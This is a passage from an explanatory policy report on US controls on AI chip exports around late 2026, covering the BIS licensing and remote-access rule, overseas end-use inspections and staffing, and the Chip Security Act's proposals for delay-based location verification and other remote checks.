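Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Press summaries have confused the transition periods. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, wrongly applies the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

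Sellers got much less time. The five-country requirement applied from 19 November, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. Johnson also described the data-centre restrictions as covering sites in countries under US arms embargoes. The rule actually depends on where the customer has its headquarters, regardless of where the data centre is.

Lawyers also expect disputes over past arrangements with Chinese customers. Many operators relied on BIS's old position that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those arrangements.

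### Checking who owns the customer

Under the rule, exporters, foreign foundries and data centres should investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Suppose a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns a Singapore cloud company, but a Shanghai investor lent the cloud company the money for its servers and chooses its directors. The share register would show no Chinese owner, but the seller should find out about the loan and who chooses the directors before deciding whether it needs a licence.

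A data centre operator also has to check who its customers' customers are, because the rule covers indirect access. If the operator rents 1,000 H100s to an Indonesian reseller that rents them to a company in Hangzhou, the rule still applies to the Hangzhou company's access. The operator can ask the reseller for its customer list, but the reseller may refuse or lie.

### What licensing by country adds

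Serial numbers help investigators work out where a chip went. A licence requirement makes the seller apply before exporting chips, so BIS learns the names of the buyer and user and the number of chips before it decides whether to allow the export. BIS can also attach conditions to the licence, such as regular reports or access for inspectors.

The November change also makes prosecution easier. Previously, the seller of a diverted server could say that a Malaysian-owned buyer had deceived it and that the sale had needed no licence. Now a sale without a licence or a valid exclusion is itself a violation, whether or not the server leaves Malaysia.

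But licensing doesn't help BIS track a server after it arrives. A front company with good paperwork can also apply for a licence, and BIS has already cleared one company, New Matrix, whose office was empty.

### Objections to the rule

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and the government's capacity to enforce the rule.

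The list of countries may include one it does not need and omit one it does. None of the main US smuggling prosecutions involves Brazil, which is on the list, although BIS may have unpublished evidence. Japan is not on the list, even though prosecutors say that one of the orders in the Supermicro case went through a Japanese company. Smugglers who find Malaysia too difficult can try a country outside the five listed, and BIS will probably learn of the new route only after some chips have passed through it. The worldwide rules on Chinese parent companies and remote access limit this problem, but they depend on the seller knowing who the buyer really is.

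The licensing burden falls mostly on honest buyers. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in the same industrial park does not. If a $250,000 server loses 30 percent of its value in a year, a three-month wait costs the buyer about $19,000. Larger companies can employ people to handle the paperwork, so the burden will be heaviest for small resellers and universities. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a paper published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies a week before the announcement, proposes four steps to keep export compliance manageable. It says that the Commerce Department has been putting more emphasis on enforcement while engaging less with industry.

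Capacity is the most serious of the three objections, because both the licences and the ownership checks depend on it. BIS has to handle applications from five more countries and judge whether unfamiliar companies are telling the truth. It also has to administer a rule that, according to its own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said they had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

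BIS could avoid checking most licence applications by refusing them, but that would push lawful customers toward Huawei. Approving most applications would keep those customers, but BIS would then have to find the few applicants that lied. It can include a right of inspection in the licence for a data centre in Johor, but someone still has to go there and switch on the servers.

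## Inspections by US officers abroad

Export control officers are BIS officials posted abroad who carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that its owner is using it as declared. BIS had only 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Together with agents who fly in from the United States, they carry out about 1,400 to 1,500 checks a year. The officer in Singapore would most likely inspect a data centre in Johor.

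### From selection to result

BIS makes some checks before deciding on a licence application, to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery. Its analysts choose most of the targets. They consider the technology, the user and the use, according to *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (Kurland, 2024), testimony by the senior career official in BIS's enforcement arm.

The analysts can only choose from transactions they know about, so the November 2026 licence requirement for five countries should give them many more sites to consider.

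A US officer has no police powers in another country, so the host government has to allow the visit and the company has to let the officer in. In many countries the officer can arrange a visit directly with the company, while other governments insist on sending their own officials. If a company refuses access that its licence requires, BIS can only punish it afterwards.

At the site, the officer checks whether the company is a real business, whether it received the goods, and whether it has kept them, used them up or sent them on. For AI servers, that should include running some of the machines, since the group in the Supermicro case allegedly fooled inspectors with replicas. The officer's findings lead to one of three results, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) describes:

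| Result | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | BIS found no violation | Trade continues |
| Unverified | BIS could not find the company, or could not establish what happened to the goods | Unverified List |
| Unfavourable | BIS found a violation, or the company gave false information | Closer review of later applications, refusal of a licence, Entity List |

About a quarter of checks end in one of the last two results. After an unfavourable check, BIS also sends agents to the exporter in the United States to find out what it knew. An exporter that was deceived usually gets a warning to be more careful.

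The Unverified List is milder than the Entity List. A company on it can still buy many US goods, but its suppliers must keep extra records and can't use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled items without applying for a licence.

### Why checks in China depend on the commerce ministry

Under a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese governments, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges each BIS visit in mainland China and sends officials along. The ministry can therefore block a check without refusing it, by never setting a date. A Chinese company that wants a visit, perhaps because it needs American parts, can't arrange one directly with BIS.

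By October 2022 the ministry had not scheduled a single check for more than two years. BIS then adopted a policy that made the delay costly for Chinese companies:

1. BIS asks the foreign government for a check.
2. If the check hasn't taken place after 60 days, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List.
3. If another 60 days pass without a completed check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List.

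If BIS asked for a visit on 1 March, for example, it could put the company on the Unverified List from 30 April and on the Entity List from 29 June.

Checks resumed quickly. BIS completed more than 90 in China in about seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*, and Kurland put the total for the policy's first year at more than 130. In 2023 BIS also added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List because it could not schedule timely checks on them. It removed 27 Chinese companies from the list in August 2023 after completing checks.

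Kurland credited the policy for the change. The end of China's pandemic restrictions, which began to lift in December 2022, could also explain it. But BIS was already reporting better cooperation early that month, so the policy probably had some effect. The pace seems to have slowed, from about 13 checks a month in the first seven months to about 8 a month after that. Some of the early visits probably came from a backlog.

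The threat works best on companies with a lot to lose and means little to a company already on the Entity List. Even when a company agrees to an inspection, 120 days is long enough for it to borrow back a machine that has gone to someone else.

Checks in China also do little to find smuggled chips, because BIS picks its targets largely from records of declared exports, which omit smuggled shipments. The checks became more relevant to AI in 2026, when BIS licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese buyers. A visit before approval would have shown that New Matrix's listed office was empty.

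### How many officers and where

These are the main published figures for BIS's staff and checks:

| Date | Figure |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2013 | 403 funded positions, 1,033 checks |
| 2022 | More than 1,100 checks in over 50 countries |
| 2023 | 1,509 checks in over 60 countries |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 585 funded positions, more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries |
| September 2024 | About 11 officers abroad |
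| June 2025 | 12 officers abroad |

The positions and two exact counts of checks come from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The 2024 count comes from the text of a House bill, H.R. 4505, on Congress.wiki.

Two of the 11 officers in January 2024 were in Beijing, and one each was in Hong Kong, Taipei and Singapore. The other six were in Frankfurt (two), Dubai, Helsinki, Istanbul and New Delhi. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, four of the five countries in the November 2026 rule, had no resident officer.

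Several of the postings have more to do with the war in Ukraine than with the chip controls. BIS made 1,304 checks related to Russia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about half of all its checks in that period.

BIS fills gaps by sending pairs of agents, called Sentinel teams, from the United States. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, said in September 2024 that BIS had no officer in South America but sometimes flew agents to Brazil, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says*. Sentinel teams have no separate budget line. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a country outside every officer's region gets a visit only once every two or three years.

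### What one regional officer could cover

How much one officer can inspect depends mostly on how thorough each visit is. The example below uses published figures for quick visits and invented figures for everything else.

1. **Quick visits.** BIS made 1,509 checks in 2023. Sentinel teams made 20 percent of those aimed at Russian diversion. If their share was the same for all checks, and the officers abroad did the rest, each of the 11 officers made about 110 a year.
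2. **Thorough visits.** Suppose that matching serial numbers, running a sample of servers, travelling and writing a report takes a week. An officer who works 44 weeks a year and spends half that time on checks can make 22 such visits. The other half goes to dealing with local governments and companies, which is also part of the job.
3. **The region.** Suppose 200 data centres and warehouses hold controlled chips and receive 2,000 deliveries a year between them. Each visit covers a different site and one delivery.

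| Staff and method | Visits a year | Share of sites | Share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, quick visits | 110 | 55% | 5.5% |
| One officer, thorough visits | 22 | 11% | 1.1% |
| Five officers, thorough visits | 110 | 55% | 5.5% |

The last row shows what would happen if BIS got the 40 extra officers it has asked for and sent four of them to this region.

Megaspeed, for example, imported chips at a rate of about 51,000 a year, enough for about 6,400 eight-chip servers. If the servers arrived 20 at a time, that was about 320 deliveries a year. An officer who made 110 quick visits, all to Megaspeed, would have followed up about a third of its deliveries and had no visits left for other companies.

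A Sentinel team usually makes 25 to 30 checks in a week, so it could match the resident officer's yearly total of quick visits in about four weeks. These trips can raise the number of checks quickly, but at five or six visits a day, a team has enough time to find an empty office and far too little to test the servers in a data centre. The number of completed checks is therefore a poor measure of how well BIS is checking AI chips.

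### Random and risk-based selection

Suppose that 10 of the 200 sites are diverting chips and that a thorough visit always exposes them. An officer who visits 22 sites a year, picked at random, will find an average of 1.1 diverting sites a year and has a 30 percent chance of finding none in a given year.

Suppose analysts flag 40 sites as suspicious, perhaps because the buyer is new or has ordered more servers than its building can power. If eight of the 10 diverters are among those 40, then 22 visits to flagged sites will find 4.4 diverters on average, four times as many.

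BIS chooses whom to visit based on risk. With so few officers, that is the better use of most visits, but it means the two diverters that no analyst flagged will never get a visit. Smugglers who learn the warning signs can also pose as ordinary customers, as Company-1 allegedly did in the Supermicro case.

Targeted checks also can't be used to estimate how common diversion is. BIS selects buyers it considers more likely to be unreliable, so the share of checks with unfavorable results, a quarter, can't be applied to all buyers. A random sample would give an unbiased estimate, though 22 visits are too few for a precise one.

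BIS could compromise by choosing a few unflagged sites at random. With 18 visits to flagged sites and four to these others, the officer would find about 3.7 diverters a year instead of 4.4. In return, every site would face some risk of inspection, and over several years BIS would learn whether it was missing diverters by relying on its warning signs.

### What a visit proves

An officer who runs a server in Johor can confirm that it is there that day, but someone could move it the next day.

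In the example with one officer and thorough visits, a randomly chosen site has an 11 percent chance of an inspection each year. If its owner ships the servers to China the day after a visit, the chance of another visit within three years is about 30 percent (1 − 0.89³). By then the chips will have lost much of their value.

A second visit also provides evidence about the time since the first. If the same chips are running in March and again in September, they have probably been there all along, because smuggling them out and back would be expensive and pointless. Inspecting two sites on the same day stops an owner from moving servers between them to be counted twice, but it takes two officers. Private auditors or video checks could cover some of the time between visits.

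Under the November rule, a licence can depend on who rents the chips, so BIS now needs to know more than whether they are present.

### What the auditors and the Senate investigation found

The rise from 403 to 585 funded positions overstates the growth in export control staff. GAO found that 104 of the 182 extra positions went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American networks and vehicles. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. The licensing arm grew only from 217 to 218, while the licence applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, from about 114 per position to about 174.

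GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS last made one in 2016 and did not mention it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017. Officials couldn't say what happened to it because the people responsible had left. When GAO asked for the calculations behind a newer staffing assessment, BIS did not supply the model. BIS may be right that it needs more people, but it has not shown that 40 is the right number of additional officers to request.

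The Commerce Department agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, which cover workforce planning and cooperation with the other agencies that review licences. In December 2025 it told auditors that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open.

The Senate report, written by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff in December 2024, gives the clearest example of checks failing to keep up with trade. Exports from four American chipmakers to Armenia, a known route to Russia, were nearly 12 times as large in 2023 as in 2021. In two fiscal years, BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in Georgia, a suspected route.

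The report is even more critical of BIS's computer systems. The core systems date from 2006. A search for a company in the licensing database may fail if the analyst types "Inc." instead of "Incorporated", and staff sometimes run overlapping searches and combine the results in spreadsheets. The investigations system can't search text inside documents. A think tank's 2022 study, cited in the report, reported that employees spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analysing it.

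These faults affect inspections. If a smuggler registers a new company under a slightly different name, an officer preparing for a visit may miss the file on the old one. Officials at another agency, the Energy Department, told GAO that they did not always know when BIS had written a background report on a foreign buyer.

BIS officials put the cost of fixing the systems at $100 million, or $25 million a year for four years. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would authorise $25 million a year through fiscal year 2029, but it would take the money from BIS's existing funds, leaving less for its other work.

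Lack of money does not explain all the problems the Senate staff found. BIS had the power to require chip companies to run proper compliance programmes but relied on voluntary guidance. It reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies between the start of fiscal year 2022 and May 2024.

### What Congress did with the request for $450 million

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted the increase that BIS requested for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. Committees in both chambers have backed most or all of it.

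| Fiscal year | Stage | BIS budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | $191 million |
| 2026 | Requested | $303 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $235 million |
| 2027 | Requested | $450 million |
| 2027 | House committee bill | $450 million |
| 2027 | Senate committee draft | $414 million |

The 2026 request would have raised the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30. Congress provided less than two thirds of the increase BIS wanted, so BIS probably could not hire all 18 additional officers.

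The 2027 request is much larger. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, 38 engineers and 40 export control officers. Together with the 12 officers from 2025, the 40 new ones would bring the total abroad to at least 52.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28. The bill would give BIS the full amount requested, 91.5 percent more than in 2026, according to the committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The Senate's draft, released on 12 November, would give BIS 8 percent less than requested (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

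BIS has to operate on the previous year's budget until Congress passes a final bill. A stopgap law keeps agencies at that level until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). BIS therefore began to administer the November rule, with its five new licensing countries, before it had any of the new money.

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had appropriated for BIS, more than a tenth of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

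### More people or different rules

BIS officials told the Senate investigators that they could and would make significantly more checks if they had more officers. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also argued that new agents would bring in enough in fines to cover their cost. In fiscal year 2025, the enforcement arm had $87 million to spend and brought in $192 million in penalties, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

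That return is a weak guide to how much money 40 more officers would bring in. The Cadence settlement alone, about $140 million, probably made up a large part of that year's total. Fines come mainly from companies that American courts can reach, while officers abroad mostly visit foreign buyers. The money also goes to the Treasury or a Justice Department fund, so BIS can't use it to hire anyone. The better argument for the officers is that they might stop chips from reaching China, which is worth paying for even if it brings in no money.

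The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* objects that almost all the funding increase goes to enforcement and very little to licensing support. Of the 425 new posts above, only the 38 engineers would help decide licence applications. Powers also wants BIS to work more closely with exporters. Honest companies make fewer mistakes when they understand the rules, which leaves officers more time to pursue deliberate violations.

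Simpler rules would also make each check easier. An officer can visit a server to confirm which country it is in, but the visit won't show who ultimately owns the buyer or who rents the chips. Dropping the ownership and rental tests would spare officers from investigating these questions, but would give up part of what the controls are meant to achieve.

The Senate staff wanted more money for BIS, but they also recommended compulsory compliance programmes, regular outside reviews of those programmes and larger fines, all of which need few extra officers. These changes would make sellers do more of the checking, and sellers such as Nvidia and Supermicro have far more staff than BIS. The changes would work less well against a company like Megaspeed, which can buy from many sellers.

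BIS could also move officers it already has, for example by sending one of the two in Frankfurt to Kuala Lumpur. That would double its presence in Southeast Asia at little cost, but it would mean fewer checks on goods that might reach Russia.

For AI chips, the case for more officers is strongest in Southeast Asia, where BIS has had one officer for a region with billions of dollars of controlled servers. In the example above, four more officers would raise the share of sites that get a thorough visit each year from about a tenth to just over half. Adding them would take time, because BIS has to recruit and train them and host governments have to accept them. Better data systems could help sooner by improving the choice of sites for existing officers to visit.

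## Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification confirms roughly where a chip is by contacting it remotely instead of visiting it. A computer could contact every running AI chip in Southeast Asia every day, while one officer there could make perhaps 22 thorough visits a year. The Chip Security Act, the main proposal to require such checks, is in the annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026. Congress had not passed the bill by then.

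Nvidia already offers software that estimates a chip's location, but data centres can choose whether to install it. The technique can show convincingly that a chip running in Johor is not in China, but not who is using it. It also doesn't work on chips that aren't running, such as those packed in a crate.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The first version, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. Licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered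 with it.

Later versions of the bill gave Commerce more time and more choice of methods. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House listed on-site audits among the acceptable methods, and an August draft extended the deadline to a year (U.S. House, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

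| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What each chip needs | Location verification | Any method Commerce accepts for detecting diversion |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they work | Nothing directs Commerce to require a "kill switch" |
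| Stronger measures later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within about three years | Optional, within about four years |

The June text lists three acceptable methods: audits at the buyer's site, location checks over a network, and attestations. An attestation is a signed statement that all the chips are accounted for, and it must come from a company that keeps continuous control of them. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from an American cloud company in Johor but require network checks from a Malaysian reseller nearby. Commerce could carry out the bill without putting location software on any chip, although news reports often call it a chip-tracking bill.

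Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version requires only "periodic" audits, which could give an owner time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. Commerce could still make the audits unannounced under this wording, and it could also act sooner than the deadlines, which are upper limits.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to adding the Act to the defence package, and he agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The package also contains two other export-control bills (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*). The House could vote within days of the package's release (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).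 The Act has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Negotiators may have changed the details since June. If the deadlines are still what they were in June and the president signs the bill at the end of December, Commerce will have until late July 2027 to choose its methods, late September to propose rules and the end of December to impose them.

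### How a delay check works

A delay check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It has five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and keeps the matching public key, which can verify the chip's signature but cannot produce one. Advanced AI chips already have such keys.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
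3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another one.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

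**Maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2**

A reply after 2 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal between them needs at least 13 milliseconds each way. A chip in Hong Kong therefore can't answer a landmark in Singapore in under 26 milliseconds. (Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. Even at that speed, the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds.)

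The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly, because cables take detours and busy equipment delays messages. The landmark's time limit has to allow for these delays. Suppose chips in Johor usually answer in 3 milliseconds but sometimes take 12. A limit of 12 milliseconds would accept a chip up to 1,200 kilometres away, which still excludes Hong Kong.

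The method is weaker close to China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not show which side of the border the chip was on. A second landmark further south would help, because the chip has to be within range of both.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that a determined owner could manipulate the network or take control of a landmark. They recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip should be. They cite estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The higher annual figure would buy 50 AI servers at $250,000 each, so cost is a weak argument against trying location checks.

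### Nvidia's software and the evidence so far

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software on this principle. The software is part of a service for monitoring GPUs in data centres. The operator installs a program that reports on the chips' condition, and Nvidia's servers use the communication delay to estimate where the chips are. Nvidia planned to introduce the location feature on its Blackwell chips.

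The service is optional, and Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS* that operators can disable or remove the program because it runs under their control. It therefore suits honest companies that want to track their own equipment, but smugglers can leave it out. Published descriptions don't include the number of operators that have installed it or an example of a diverted chip that it exposed.

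BIS could make the software more useful by requiring it as a condition of a licence, and Nvidia could require it as a condition of sale. Investigators would then have a reason to look into any chip that stopped responding.

Nvidia has reportedly been more positive about compulsory checks in private than its trade group has been in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

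The engineering evidence favours Foster on feasibility. Besides Nvidia's own software, there is a rudimentary but successful prototype for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, so the method doesn't depend on the newest chips. The association has a better case on testing. A working prototype shows that a chip can sign a message and that a server can time the reply, but not how often chips that are where they should be would fail the check on ordinary networks, or how well the method would work against an owner trying to defeat it. Answering those questions would take a field trial at many data centres, with a team of testers trying to defeat the check as smugglers would.

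### The proposal to use 5G

In November 2026, Rajaraman and other engineers at Texas A&M University proposed putting a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU to avoid the delays of the ordinary internet. Each approved data centre would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed phone company. The chip would reply through this cell rather than through the owner's computers.

The main benefit of low-delay 5G is a more consistent reply time. In the engineers' simulation, honest replies took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds on ordinary 5G, while the low-delay version reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds. Each millisecond of variation lets a dishonest owner hide about 100 kilometres of extra distance, so 2.6 milliseconds allows about 260 kilometres. With low-delay 5G, the simulated system rejected every reply that had come through an extra 300 kilometres of fibre. With ordinary 5G, the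 extra fibre had to be 2,000 kilometres long before the system rejected every reply.

The chip would also receive a short "lease", or permission to keep working, after each successful check. It would stop computing if the lease ran out before it passed another check.

These results come from a simulation with one chip in each cell and no other traffic, whereas a real cell might serve thousands of chips. The engineers also designed a check against the phone company's records to catch fake base stations, but they have not yet simulated it.

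The 5G proposal goes well beyond the Chip Security Act. The June text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips or limits on how they work, and the 5G system needs both. The system would also take years to put in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that advanced controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

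### What a delay check cannot show

If a chip in Johor responds in 2 milliseconds every day for a year, it has almost certainly stayed in the area, and the signatures show that it is the same chip. The non-working replicas in the Supermicro case could not have passed this test.

The chip's replies would be the same whether the user was a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company renting the chip over the internet, and whether the chip was recommending videos or training a model for a weapons laboratory. For the H200s that BIS has licensed for China, a delay check could confirm that a chip was near Beijing but not that the approved buyer still had it.

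Other data, such as power use and network traffic, can help identify the work chips are doing. Ansari describes software that used such data to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy. That result comes from cooperative data centres, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against operators who disguise what they are doing.

A chip can't respond to a delay check without power. Delay checks therefore don't work while chips are on a ship or in a warehouse, and they would have revealed nothing about the sealed crates that US inspectors found at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre. A missing response is informative only if BIS knows which chips should be running. The June text would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without that record, BIS might never notice that a chip had failed to make its first report.

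### Other ways to check without sending an officer

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay checks with several alternatives that they think BIS or companies could introduce within about a year. They rate how hard each one is to evade and how much access it needs.

| Method | What happens | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay checks | A landmark times a signed reply | High | Not invasive |
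| Return requests | The owner sends in randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Fixed cameras | An inspector watches the site remotely | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Guided video tours | Staff carry a camera where the inspector tells them | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Customer checks | The seller investigates the buyer and its owners | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | An outside auditor reviews the seller's work | Medium | Not invasive |
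| Audits of rented computing | An auditor reviews how much each customer used | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Document tracing | An auditor follows sample chips through the paperwork | Low | Not invasive |
| Comparing use with business | An auditor asks whether the stated use fits the company | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection, for comparison | An inspector examines the chips | High | Invasive |

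The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on trials. "High" means that state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional smugglers would all find a method difficult to evade. That seems generous for delay checks, given the weaknesses the researchers describe. It is also generous for on-site inspections that rely on reading labels.

**Return requests** are the most unusual idea. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If 5 percent of a data centre's chips were missing, a request for 60 chips from that site would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For a large site, the number needed barely depends on the site's size.

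Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, so a single request for 60 chips would more than double the work. The burden is small only if BIS spreads its requests over many sites, in which case BIS learns little about each one. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

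**Video** works better when the inspector controls it. During a guided tour, the inspector can ask staff to open a particular server or hold up a code, so they can't pass off an old recording as live. AI-generated video is a growing threat, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage and keep one another in view. Nuclear inspectors have used sealed cameras for years, but the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme while inspecting the country's declared sites. Cameras in a declared data centre would likewise miss chips in an undeclared warehouse.

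**Customer checks** happen before a sale, when the seller can still refuse to supply the chips. The seller collects the names of the buyer's owners and directors and compares them with government blacklists, usually with commercial software. The software relies on company records, which may not show who controls a buyer like Megaspeed. Document tracing has a similar weakness because it relies on chain-of-custody records, which resellers can lose or falsify.

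**Audits of rented computing** became more relevant in November 2026, when BIS began restricting large-scale remote access. An auditor could use a data centre's allocation and billing records to check whether any Chinese customer rented more chips than the new limit allows. But a customer could split its work among several providers, so auditors would have to share information.

Private auditors could do most of this work and increase the number of checks without many new officials, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. They would have a conflict of interest if the companies they audited could choose and pay them, as Megaspeed did with the law firm now counting its chips. BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning the auditors itself, repeating some of their checks and withdrawing accreditation from those who miss obvious problems.

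### Objections and replies

Chips that haven't moved will sometimes fail a check. If one check in a thousand fails by chance, a data centre that checks 10,000 chips a day will get about 10 false alarms daily. Rajaraman and colleagues suggest acting only when a chip has failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, a chip that hasn't moved has about a one in a million chance of failing that many. A chip that has moved to China should fail every time, so daily checks would flag it after nine days.

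In practice, a damaged cable can delay responses from thousands of chips at once, so failures are not independent. Investigators would need to treat a whole site that stops responding differently from a few chips that do. The June text allows for this by requiring Commerce to give companies reasonable time to verify or repair a failed mechanism before reporting it.

Security is a more serious concern, because any new software on a chip could contain a flaw, and every chip that ran it would have the same flaw. A delay check needs very little access, since the chip only has to sign a number, not reveal what it is computing. The June text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Independent experts should still examine the software before millions of chips depend on it.

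Chipmakers fear losing sales to rivals whose chips have no such checks. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told Congress that verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). These companies would profit from the Act, so their forecast deserves as much caution as the chipmakers'. Faster approvals depend on BIS, and the June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms but does not guarantee them. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and two other tests are met.

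In July 2026, Beijing denounced all three export-control measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Such distrust matters little for chips that cannot legally go to China anyway, but Nvidia could lose some licensed H200 sales because of it, and buyers in other countries may share it. Publishing the software's code would let buyers check what it reports, though some would still prefer a chip that reports nothing to an American company.

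The Act would also not cover chips that smugglers have already taken to China, because it would apply only to new exports and later resales abroad. Nvidia could offer an update for older chips, but people who hold smuggled ones have no reason to install it. The benefit would grow as new chips replace old ones, and within a few years verification could cover much of the computing power that matters.

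### What still needs a visit, the police or a refusal to sell

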